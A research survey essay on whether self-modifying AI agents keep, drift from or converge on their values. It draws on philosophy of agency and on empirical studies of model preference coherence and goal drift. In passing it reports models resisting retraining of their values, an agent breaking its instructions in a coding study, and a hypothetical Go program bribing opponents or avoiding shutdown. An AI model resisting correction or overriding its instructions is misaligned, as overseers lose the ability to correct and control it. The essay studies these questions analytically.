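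The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with humans to rule the universe, and that if they were, humans could change their environment faster than ants could adapt. That may well be true of ants, but the commenter's example relies on programs that would adapt far faster. Nobody has shown which kind of agent would win, and the answer probably varies by environment. If the simple ones won, the most common agents might have no terminal values, only habits that make them spread.

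### Can a singleton escape competition?

All these pressures depend on competition. A singleton, a single agent or institution with no effective rivals, might keep a value that would have lost in an open contest. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI would make such an institution feasible. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the institution, they argue, it could pursue any of a wide variety of values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not claim that this is likely.

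The institution could guard against value drift by storing its values in many places and using digital error correction to repair damaged copies. For an unfamiliar decision, it could start a fresh copy of an AI that still had the original values, give that copy only the information it needed, and ask for its judgment. It could also take a majority vote among many AIs with slightly different experiences. If each had an independent 1% chance of judging wrongly, a majority vote of three would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote of five about 0.001% of the time.

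Voting removes only random errors, since AIs that share a flaw will all vote the same way. Finnveden and colleagues are therefore less sure about preventing drift than about storing information or fending off rivals. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider questions that might change its values. It could even halt technological progress, but then it might be unable to escape when the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

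Finnveden and colleagues also argue that when one institution dominates, most of the advantage that one value might have over another disappears. A slight advantage can decide a contest between evenly matched rivals, but a powerless faction is unlikely to gain enough from its values to overthrow an institution that controls almost everything. This holds only if the institution restrains its rivals. If it had 99.9% of all resources but let its rivals' resources grow 1% faster per period than its own, they would catch up after about 690 periods. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect the institution to watch other groups closely enough to stop them from building a comparable institution or leaving to settle in space.

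*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls lock-in the strongest objection to its argument, but doubts that a singleton could stop competing. A singleton would still have to look out for new threats, repair itself, manage a solar system and police its own descendants. These tasks all take intelligence, so the pressure to become more intelligent would continue. Its author has also compared singletons to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their own worlds for a time and then broke up.

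Past empires may be poor guides to how long an institution run by AIs could last. Finnveden and colleagues attribute much of the instability of states to foreign invasion, ageing leaders and supporters who switch sides. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost the Second World War. A worldwide institution run by loyal AIs would have no foreign enemies, unless it met an alien civilisation, and its staff wouldn't grow old.

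The need for constant vigilance suggests that a singleton would have to stay intelligent, but it could do so for the sake of paperclips, as a castle's owner may pay guards forever without coming to value guards for their own sake. Competition among the singleton's own parts needn't change this. Berglas notes that an AI drops its old theorem-proving component when a better one becomes available. But a paperclip singleton would judge components by how well they helped it make paperclips, so the winning components would serve the value it already had.

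Finnveden and colleagues think their claim could fail in one other way. Institutions that pursued ambitious moral philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with. In that case, only institutions that refused to ask certain questions could keep their original values.

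## Could reflection lead agents with different values to the same one?

Finnveden and colleagues allow that ambitious moral philosophy might make every institution behave alike. If it did, the institutions' starting values would stop mattering, even without competition. Reflection could also make the starting values of individual agents stop mattering, but only if it led agents with different values to the same ones.

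By the contraction mapping theorem, all agents would approach the same values if each round of reflection shrank the distance between any two sets of values to at most *c* times its former size, where *c* is a fixed number below 1. (The theorem also requires the space of values to have no gaps, so that a sequence that closes in on something has something to reach.)

For example, suppose an agent values each paperclip at *w*, a number between 0 and 1, and each staple at 1 − *w*. In every round of reflection, *w* moves halfway to 0.7.

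| Rounds of reflection | Agent that starts at 0.1 | Agent that starts at 0.9 | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.6994 | 0.7002 | 0.0008 |

Now suppose that reflection changes nothing. The two agents stay at 0.1 and 0.9, and every weight from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. The argument for value preservation leads us to expect this map.

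The pull towards 0.7 is an assumption. If the pull were towards 0.2, the theorem would still apply and every agent would end at 0.2. An agent would also have reason to resist the pull. Suppose the agent that starts at 0.1 has wire for 1,000 items. It makes 1,000 staples, worth 900 by its original values. After one round its weight is 0.4 and it would still make staples, but after two rounds it would make 1,000 paperclips, worth only 100 by its original values. If it foresees the second round and can't stop after the first, it will refuse to begin.

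The fixed proportion matters too. If the distance between two agents shrank by a quarter in the first round, a ninth in the second, a sixteenth in the third and so on, they would keep getting closer but always stay more than half as far apart as they started.

### Goertzel's metagoal

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel uses the theorem in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. His system spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals and some on a "metagoal", which limits how those goals may change. The change in its goals over each interval must be less than *c* times the change over the previous interval.

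He then describes the whole system, including its memory, by a probability distribution over its possible states. He argues that any two starting distributions move closer together, on average, from one period to the next, so that the system settles into a single distribution. Its goals would still fluctuate slightly because random events would keep disturbing them.

But the theorem requires comparing two agents, and the metagoal only compares an agent with its own past. Suppose each change is half the size of the one before. An agent that starts at 0.1 and first moves by 0.2 goes to 0.3, 0.4, 0.45 and so on, approaching 0.5. A second agent that starts at 0.5 and makes the same changes approaches 0.9. Both agents obey the metagoal, but they stay 0.4 apart.

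Goertzel gives only a heuristic argument for the step from one comparison to the other, and he lists ways it could fail. The metagoal might be too weak to outweigh random disturbances, or the measure of distance might leave out something important. The system might also have several stable sets of goals, and an argument for a single end point has to rule that out.

If the map did bring all starting points together, the goals a system's makers gave it would make no difference in the long run. That would also defeat his purpose, because he wants the system to keep roughly those goals.

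### Could moral reasons supply the pull?

Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals, and asks how many points such paths could converge to. He credits Armstrong with observing that the orthogonality thesis suggests most goals are possible end points. At the other extreme, there would be only one end point, the goal that an objectively true morality prescribes.

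Reflection could lead agents with different values to the same one only if three conditions hold: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and knowing it compels such an agent to act on it. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Even if they hold, true morality might rank some options equally, and agents could then break the ties in different ways.

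Reflection could also have a few end points. Suppose agents with a weight below 0.5 move halfway to 0.2 in each round, and all others move halfway to 0.7. Two agents that start at 0.49 and 0.51 then move to 0.345 and 0.605, so the gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.26. Häggström notes that in a case like this, an AI's designers would need to make sure it started with a goal that would lead to a good end point.

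*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) gives a reason to expect intelligent agents to revise their goals. It distinguishes instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which can also step back from a task and ask what matters. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

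Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who fear such a program suppose it could realise that bribing its opponent would let it win, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think about things so far outside the game would never think that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.

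Häggström replies that the program could consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, but might correctly reject it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false when killing all humans leaves the number of wins unchanged, because the utility is then zero. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the program can agree that the claim is true and still not care.

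The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that an AI that switched for this reason would never have had making paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some further measure. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which the Tall Order would make impossible.

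Müller and Cannon are right that people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. But they don't claim that all reflective agents would agree, and people who reflect carefully change their goals in different directions. Müller and Cannon describe ends-rationality, the choice of ends for reasons, which would lead every agent to the same end only if every agent responded to the same reasons.

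### Petersen's argument from coherence

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to reach ethics without assuming that moral facts can move an agent. His argument has five steps:

1. Most goals are too complex to program in full. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, or one that snaps when anyone uses it. So an AI has to learn its final goal.
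2. Learning requires a standard, but any standard with much content would itself be the AI's real final goal. Petersen's solution is coherence, which means fitting goals and beliefs together so that they support one another. He thinks this standard is substantive enough to guide learning but too formal to be a goal.
3. A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves.
4. For software, there is no sharp line between a future self, a copy and a descendant. So the AI sees itself as part of a line of agents with a common goal. The line also runs back to its designers, and no sharp line separates their goals from other people's.
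5. An AI that forms its goals by making everyone's goals cohere is reasoning ethically.

Petersen illustrates the third step with Hortense, a character from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks she looks more like two agents in conflict than one agent with odd tastes.

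The fourth step is harder to accept. A paperclip agent cares what its successors want because their actions affect how many paperclips there will be, but it has no such reason to care what its designers wanted. Their wishes are good evidence of what they meant by "paperclip", but only an agent that wants to do what they meant will act on that evidence. Suppose the designers wanted clips that people could use, and the AI has come to value any wire bent into the right shape. It could fully understand why they were disappointed, and its goals and beliefs would still be consistent with each other.

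The fifth step also allows more than one end point. Suppose 60 people want a park on a piece of land and 40 want a library. An AI could build the park because more people want it, or give 60% of the land to a park and 40% to a library. Each policy is coherent and takes everyone into account, so two AIs could follow Petersen's method and adopt different goals.

Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He exempts goals simple enough to need no learning. If designers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size, his argument would give no reason to expect the AI to want anything else.

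### Is there an argument that moves every mind?

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that even in principle, some possible minds will not agree with us. He considered all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, of which there may be about two to the trillionth power. A claim about all of them is false if even one is an exception, so it has that many chances to be false. However convincing an argument is, then, we should expect some possible mind to reject it.

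How a mind responds to an argument depends on how that mind works. According to *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, another post in the same series, there is always some possible mind that works differently.

Yudkowsky's argument is a serious problem for the claim that *every* possible agent would come to hold the same value. It is less of a problem for the claim that nearly all agents people actually build would, because the "chances" in the argument count possible minds and don't measure how likely each mind is to exist.

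The argument also does not show that morality is arbitrary. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that Yudkowsky meant it to apply to everything, including mathematics. Some possible mind would reject the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but the theorem is still true.

Arguments about facts still differ from arguments about ends. An agent has to reason fairly well to get what it wants. If a mind doesn't want to die, believes that a drink would kill it, and concludes that it should therefore have the drink, it will soon die. So some arguments in mathematics and science may persuade every agent that functions at all. A paperclip agent that makes mistakes in arithmetic will make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to correct its mistakes. But it loses no paperclips by not caring about people, so it has no similar reason to start caring.

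### Does being an agent commit one to certain aims?

Someone could insist that a mind that rejects the supposed universal value isn't really an agent. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply in his series and treats it as a mere choice of definition, but several philosophers have defended a more careful version called constitutivism. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes constitutivism as a family of attempts to ground norms in the aims, motives or standards that make something an action or an agent.

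The usual comparison is with chess. If you move your rook diagonally because you feel like it, you are no longer playing chess. Similarly, if having a certain aim is essential to being an agent, anything without that aim isn't an agent. A self-modifying agent would therefore have to keep the aim to remain an agent, whatever else it changed.

Christine Korsgaard argues that to act is to make oneself into a single agent. An action is something the person as a whole does, unlike a sneeze, which merely happens to her. When a person's impulses conflict, she can act as a whole only by following a principle she regards as her own. The principle must be general, because a person who followed a new one with every impulse would be just a heap of impulses.

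In an earlier argument, Korsgaard says we get our reasons from identities such as parent or teacher, and we need these identities because, as human beings, we must act for reasons. She concludes that if we value anything, we must value our own humanity. She also thinks reasons are essentially shareable, so we must value the humanity of others as well.

Petersen cites an objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. Such a person could follow one general principle all his life, and so be as unified as Korsgaard requires. To answer the objection, she would have to rely on her claim that reasons are shareable. But this Caligula may understand that his victims have reasons to escape without taking those reasons as his own.

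David Velleman proposes a different aim, self-understanding. If you are walking down a street and suddenly can't think what you are doing there, you will probably stop until you remember. Velleman infers that we want to know what we are doing while we do it, and that this wish turns mere behaviour into action. So agents tend to do what makes sense to them, given their desires and their idea of themselves. He thinks this aim indirectly favours something like a moral way of life, because people who live together find it easier to understand themselves if they also make sense to one another. But making paperclips already makes perfect sense to an agent that knows it wants paperclips.

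Michael Smith comes closest to deriving a terminal value that all agents should share. He holds that an agent, like a clock, has a function it can perform well or badly. An agent's function is to know the world and satisfy its desires in it. Some desires get in the way. For instance, an agent that wants to believe something comforting may ignore evidence against it. An agent also relies on its later self to finish what it begins. Smith concludes that an ideal agent would have two dominant desires: to help ensure that agents have the capacities to know and to act, and not to interfere with their use of those capacities. He thinks it would be arbitrary for an agent to restrict these desires to itself.

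The paperclip agent can reply that it already avoids interfering with its later self, because interference would result in fewer paperclips. By its own standard, treating the staple agent differently isn't arbitrary, since the staple agent would use up wire.

Even if Smith is right, agents could still differ in their other desires. Suppose two ideal agents each find an uninhabited planet that nobody else will ever need. One could cover its planet with paperclips and the other with staples, and neither would interfere with anybody. They would share some values, but reflection wouldn't have led them to one terminal value.

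### Agents and "shmagents"

Enoch's best-known objection, from 2006, is that one might not care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim agency is supposed to involve. If Korsgaard tells it that nobody can act without aiming to constitute themselves, it can answer that it is happy to perform "shmactions" instead, just as someone who dislikes the rules of chess can play a similar game with other rules. Enoch thinks that even if an aim is essential to agency, we still need a reason to be agents, and constitutivists can't get that reason from the nature of agency alone.

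Some constitutivists answer that agency is inescapable. You can stop playing chess, but asking whether to be an agent already involves weighing reasons, which is something agents do. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have considerably overestimated the objection, because both sides misunderstand what gives agency's norm its authority.

*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. By analogy, a chess player may have a reason to protect her king even if she had no particular reason to start the game.

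These replies may explain what agents have reason to do, but they help less with predicting what a self-modifying agent will become. People can hardly choose to go on living as shmagents, but a program might be able to rewrite itself as one. Suppose the paperclip agent uses 5% of its resources on the aim that agency requires, so it will make 950 paperclips if it keeps the aim and 1,000 if it deletes the aim. It can reason as an agent, conclude that deleting the aim is better, and delete it. If the norms of agency bind only agents, the resulting shmagent won't be violating them.

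A constitutivist might answer that nothing could pursue paperclips effectively without the aim. The agent would then keep it, but only as a means.

### Is what survives a value or a capacity?

*The Reflective Stability Theorem* (2025) makes a related claim about self-modification. It comes from the Axionic project, to which McFadzean's paper on goal interpretation also belongs. The post says that any agent capable of coherent self-modification must preserve three structures, which it calls the Sovereign Kernel:

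- The agent regards its future selves as itself.
- It can represent different possible futures as its own to choose between.
- It can evaluate and revise its own preferences.

According to the post, an agent needs all three to judge any proposed change. It would have to rely on them even to justify destroying them, which the post calls "a self-referential impossibility".

But an agent needs these structures only until it has made the decision. A manager can use her authority to abolish her own job, and she needs no authority afterwards. Suppose the paperclip agent would make 1,000 paperclips as it is, but could replace itself with a simple factory that can't reflect and would make 1,200. It can picture both futures, compare the totals, choose the factory and then stop reflecting, all without incoherence.

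The formal statement of the theorem is weaker and so easier to defend. It covers agents that maintain "coherent counterfactual authorship" while they modify themselves. Counterfactual authorship is the post's name for the second structure, so these agents preserve the second structure by definition.

The post also argues that an agent can't coherently value its own agency while denying the same value to agents built like it. From this it derives a rule against destroying other agents' options. But recognising that others make choices doesn't require valuing their choices. A chess player has to think of her opponent as choosing between moves, and she uses this to leave him without a good move.

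The three structures aren't terminal values. The post says that reflective agents don't have fixed goals, and that they can refine and reorder their values while preserving the Kernel. A paperclip agent and a staple agent could both have all three structures. If the paperclip agent would give them up for 200 more paperclips, it values them only because they help it make paperclips.

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) also argues that self-modification depends on something that doesn't change, but is much less confident that this unchanging part will last. When a system modifies itself, one part acts on another, and the part making the change must stay the same at least until the change is complete. Perrier calls such a part a "supplement", a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida.

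The formal version uses three operations. *U* updates the system, *D* uses tests to distinguish its features, and *R* produces the system's description of itself. Two operations commute if their order makes no difference, and Perrier defines a supplement as whatever commutes with *U*. If an update changes the tests, then *U* and *D* don't commute. Perrier proves that *U* and *R* then generally don't commute either, if *R* is built from *D* and parts the update doesn't change.

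For example, suppose a system measures one of its parts with an internal ruler and records a length of 10 units. An update then doubles the length of the unit but leaves the part and the record alone. The record still gives 10, but a new measurement gives 5. The system's description of itself therefore depends on whether it makes it before or after the update, although the part hasn't changed.

Perrier concludes that when a system can modify the tests by which it recognises itself, its identity depends on which features an observer chooses to hold fixed. Perrier's theorem has exceptions where the effects of an update cancel out, so it doesn't prove that nothing could last. Designers can also keep something fixed. One of Perrier's examples is the Gödel machine, a proposed self-improving program that keeps the background assumptions of its proofs fixed. Goertzel's most flexible model lets the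 goals, the metagoal and the measure of distance all change, but to analyse it he has to add a fixed "super-metric" that the system itself doesn't use.

Even if some part must stay fixed during each change, it needn't be the same part every time. Suppose a program has two modules. The first rewrites the second, and then the new second module rewrites the first. One module stayed fixed during each change, but neither original module is left. The program's goal may still be to make paperclips if each module copied that goal into the other, or it may now be to make staples if one of them didn't. The need for a fixed part doesn't determine which goal the program ends up with, because the same editing code could write either one.

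## What do present AI systems show about stable values?

Nobody has built a system that rewrites itself without limit, so no experiment can show where such a process would end. The language models that went through repeated rounds of self-improvement in 2026 changed only their own prompts. Studies of trained systems can address two narrower questions: whether these systems have settled values, and whether those values hold as the systems become more capable or work for longer.

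### Why would a trained system have a fixed goal?

The argument for value preservation explains why an agent that already has a utility function would keep it, but not how the agent came to have one. Training rewards whatever works in the situations that come up, so it could leave a system with many aims that matter in different circumstances. People can plan in almost any field, yet their goals often change, and they don't always mind.

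The usual reply is that unstable goals tend to give way to more stable ones. Suppose an agent wants paperclips on odd days and staples on even days, and each morning melts down whatever it made the day before. On an odd day, it can see that there would be more paperclips if it wanted them every day, so it would like to make that goal permanent. On an even day, it would like to do the same for staples. It always wants its goal to stop changing, but which goal it wants to keep depends on the day. If it learns on an odd day how to rewrite itself, it will want paperclips from then on, unless its odd-day and even-day selves have already agreed on a mixture of the two goals.

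This is a reason to expect more capable systems to have more settled values, but not to expect them all to settle on the same values. It also assumes that the agent cares on odd days about what happens on even days, and a trained system might not.

### An early test of reflective stability

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) describe how a language model's goals might become unstable as it gets better at long tasks. They picture an agent's plans as a stack, with its highest goals at the top and its current step at the bottom. A good planner reconsiders a level of the stack when doing so, given everything it now knows, would change what it does next. An agent that followed this rule at every level would also reconsider its highest goals, and its behaviour could change suddenly if it abandoned one of them.

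This requires the agent to step back at the right moments and to be disposed to change its high-level preferences when it examines them. Lucassen and colleagues call these two conditions risk factors, and they tested for both, mainly by comparing GPT-3.5-turbo with the more capable GPT-4.

To study stepping back, the researchers gave models quadratic equations that don't factorise and told them to start by factoring. A model could succeed only by abandoning that method and using the quadratic formula. The researchers interrupted its written reasoning at intervals and asked whether it should switch methods. GPT-4 became much more likely to favour switching just before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. However, different wordings of the question produced quite different answers, and the researchers had no good way to choose between them. In another test of planning, four models had to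 find the highest-paying of three slot machines, and the results showed no clear trend with scale.

To study preferences, the researchers asked the models which of two cards they would rather have in the card game Dominion, then looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. (A trader could charge someone with these preferences for a series of swaps that left them with the card they started with.) Across 50 random sets of six cards, GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When they pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to do so, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept the cycle.

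Lucassen and colleagues concluded that both risk factors rise with scale and capability, though they called their results very preliminary. Their conclusion about preferences is the weaker one, because GPT-4 had fewer cycles, which suggests that its preferences were more stable to begin with. The researchers admit that this is hard to interpret. Cards are also only a means to winning, so a player that removes the cycles from its ranking of cards still has the goal of winning.

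Even if these were terminal values, a wish to remove cycles wouldn't determine which option the agent ends up ranking highest. An agent with the cycle above could remove it by reversing any one of its three preferences. Reversing the preference for C over A would put A highest, reversing A over B would put B highest, and reversing B over C would put C highest.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

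Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Utility functions predicted larger models' choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). When answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also less favourable to futures that reversed their strongest preferences, as the argument for value preservation predicts.

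The same study found that the utilities of larger models were more alike, which is the nearest thing to evidence for attraction. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data caused the similarity. None of the models had chosen its own values or built a successor, so we can learn little about self-modification from this result.

The models also did not seem to be converging on power. The researchers scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, then compared these scores with the models' utilities. The correlation was moderate for non-coercive power and neither rose nor fell with scale. Larger models were more averse to coercive power.

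A ranking of 500 fixed outcomes may not extend to new ones. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checking these "ladders", they kept 100 and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. As the versions get better, a model with coherent values should never become less likely to choose them over a given unrelated outcome. A model that chose the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48% would fail the test.

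Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of these comparisons passed. The models still picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 97.3% of the time. The test is strict, however. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of comparisons would pass. The models' preferences mostly moved in the right direction, but with frequent local reversals.

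Larger models weren't always more coherent. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that passed for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent. They also conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. That holds for this family, but another model, GLM-4.5, passed more comparisons without reasoning (79.5%) than with it (70.7%).

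The results also depended on the subject. With reasoning, the models passed 89% of comparisons about life and species but 39% of those about personal freedom. A system might therefore have settled values on some subjects but not others, and a single coherence score would not show this difference.

### Do models act on the preferences they state?

A model could rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring about the ones it ranks highest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund one outcome from either the top third or the bottom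 third of that model's ranking.

Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Excluding ties, they preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct plea for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models writing them were capable of better work. Their work also got worse when success would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the outcome altogether.

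An agent that wanted an outcome for its own sake would normally work harder to get it. These models might have doubted that the sponsor would pay, or cared too little about the difference between two good causes. But the result makes it risky to treat a utility function fitted to a model's answers as its terminal values. The same caution applies to the finding that larger models dislike having their preferences reversed, which also comes from stated choices.

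*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines consistency differently, by testing whether models repeat the same mistakes. When a model attempts a question many times, its error is systematic if it always gives the same wrong answer and mostly random if its wrong answers vary. The paper measures the random share of total error in science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety.

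The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more random their errors became. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Averaging over several attempts reduced the randomness.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AIs are less likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. But random errors don't imply unstable values. A paperclip agent might try to repair a machine in ten different ways and fail each time, while wanting paperclips throughout. The study measures how reliably a system hits a target that the researchers set, and a system could miss it at random because it lacks skill or a stable goal.

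### Do long-running agents keep their goals?

Studies of "goal drift" give a model a goal in its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a task, and test whether it keeps to that goal. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four models manage an imaginary investment fund, with the goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing carbon emissions. They then used news articles and stakeholder emails to press the models to do the opposite. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that a model invests according to its goal. If that share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

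When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. So agents drifted away from profit as well as towards it. Telling an agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

The researchers also tested whether a means can turn into an end, as Nick Land claims it does. They told agents to pursue profit as a step towards reducing emissions, then to switch to reducing emissions directly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit, and when more pressure followed the switch, it usually described its goal as something close to profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly even after 64 rounds.

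To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' record of pursuing profit with meaningless strings. The agents still drifted, and did so more often when there were more strings. They drifted much less when the researchers used a single filler message of the same length instead. This suggests that the agents were copying their earlier pattern of behaviour and had not come to value profit, though the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

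Newer models drift less, but not in every situation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Many continued its mistakes, some even though they could identify the correct goal. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient.

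An agent that takes over another's work resembles a successor, and here it could pick up its predecessor's drift from the record alone. The record could also make a model keep a goal for too long. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions halfway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually adopted the new goal, so the other models' persistence may only look like value preservation.

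Goals given in a prompt may also conflict with values a model learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding models on a series of 12 programming tasks, with ten runs per condition. In one condition, the instructions put speed above security, while comments in the code argued for security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking its instructions in every run. It rarely did so when the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

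One could describe this as drift away from the assigned goal or as preservation of a value from training. Some of the comments were presented as coming from auditors or lawyers, so a model might reasonably have taken them as newer instructions. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved towards protecting users' privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from it.

In all three drift studies, the goals came from a prompt. Values that come from training may be more persistent. Other researchers have found that models sometimes try to prevent retraining from changing their values, even without being prompted to.

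### A measurement that could decide between the explanations

These results don't clearly favour preservation, drift or convergence on one value. Newer models keep to an assigned goal under pressure, but this may be because they follow instructions well. The drift depends heavily on the recent text in the model's context, and often looks more like imitation than a change in the model's goals. The similarity between large models may come from their training data.

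A better test would follow values through several generations of self-modification. Researchers could train copies of one model to have different terminal values, then let each copy design a more capable successor, which would design another, and so on. At each generation, they would measure the system's values from the trade-offs it makes as well as from its statements.

Suppose two copies start out spending 90% of their wire on paperclips and the rest on staples, and two others start out spending 10% on paperclips. The table shows what we might find after many generations under each of the three explanations.

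| Explanation | Share spent on paperclips by the two lines that started at 90% | Share spent on paperclips by the two lines that started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | 90% and 90% | 10% and 10% |
| Random drift | 75% and 30% | 55% and 5% |
| Convergence on one value | 60% and 60% | 60% and 60% |

Researchers could detect random drift by checking whether lines of AI systems with the same starting value grow apart, and convergence by checking whether lines with different starting values grow more alike. No existing study has made either comparison across generations of successors.

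If all four lines reached 60%, researchers would still have to rule out a common cause. They could repeat the experiment with models trained on different data. If the new models' lines all ended at 20%, the data would have determined the value, rather than self-modification alone. Researchers would also need a control group in which they retrained each model without letting it choose its successor, to see whether retraining alone changed its values.

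If the lines stayed at 90% and 10%, the self-modifying systems would have protected the goals they inherited. The April 2026 essay lists this among the findings that would count against its claim. But a few dozen generations would be too few to rule out errors that build up over thousands.
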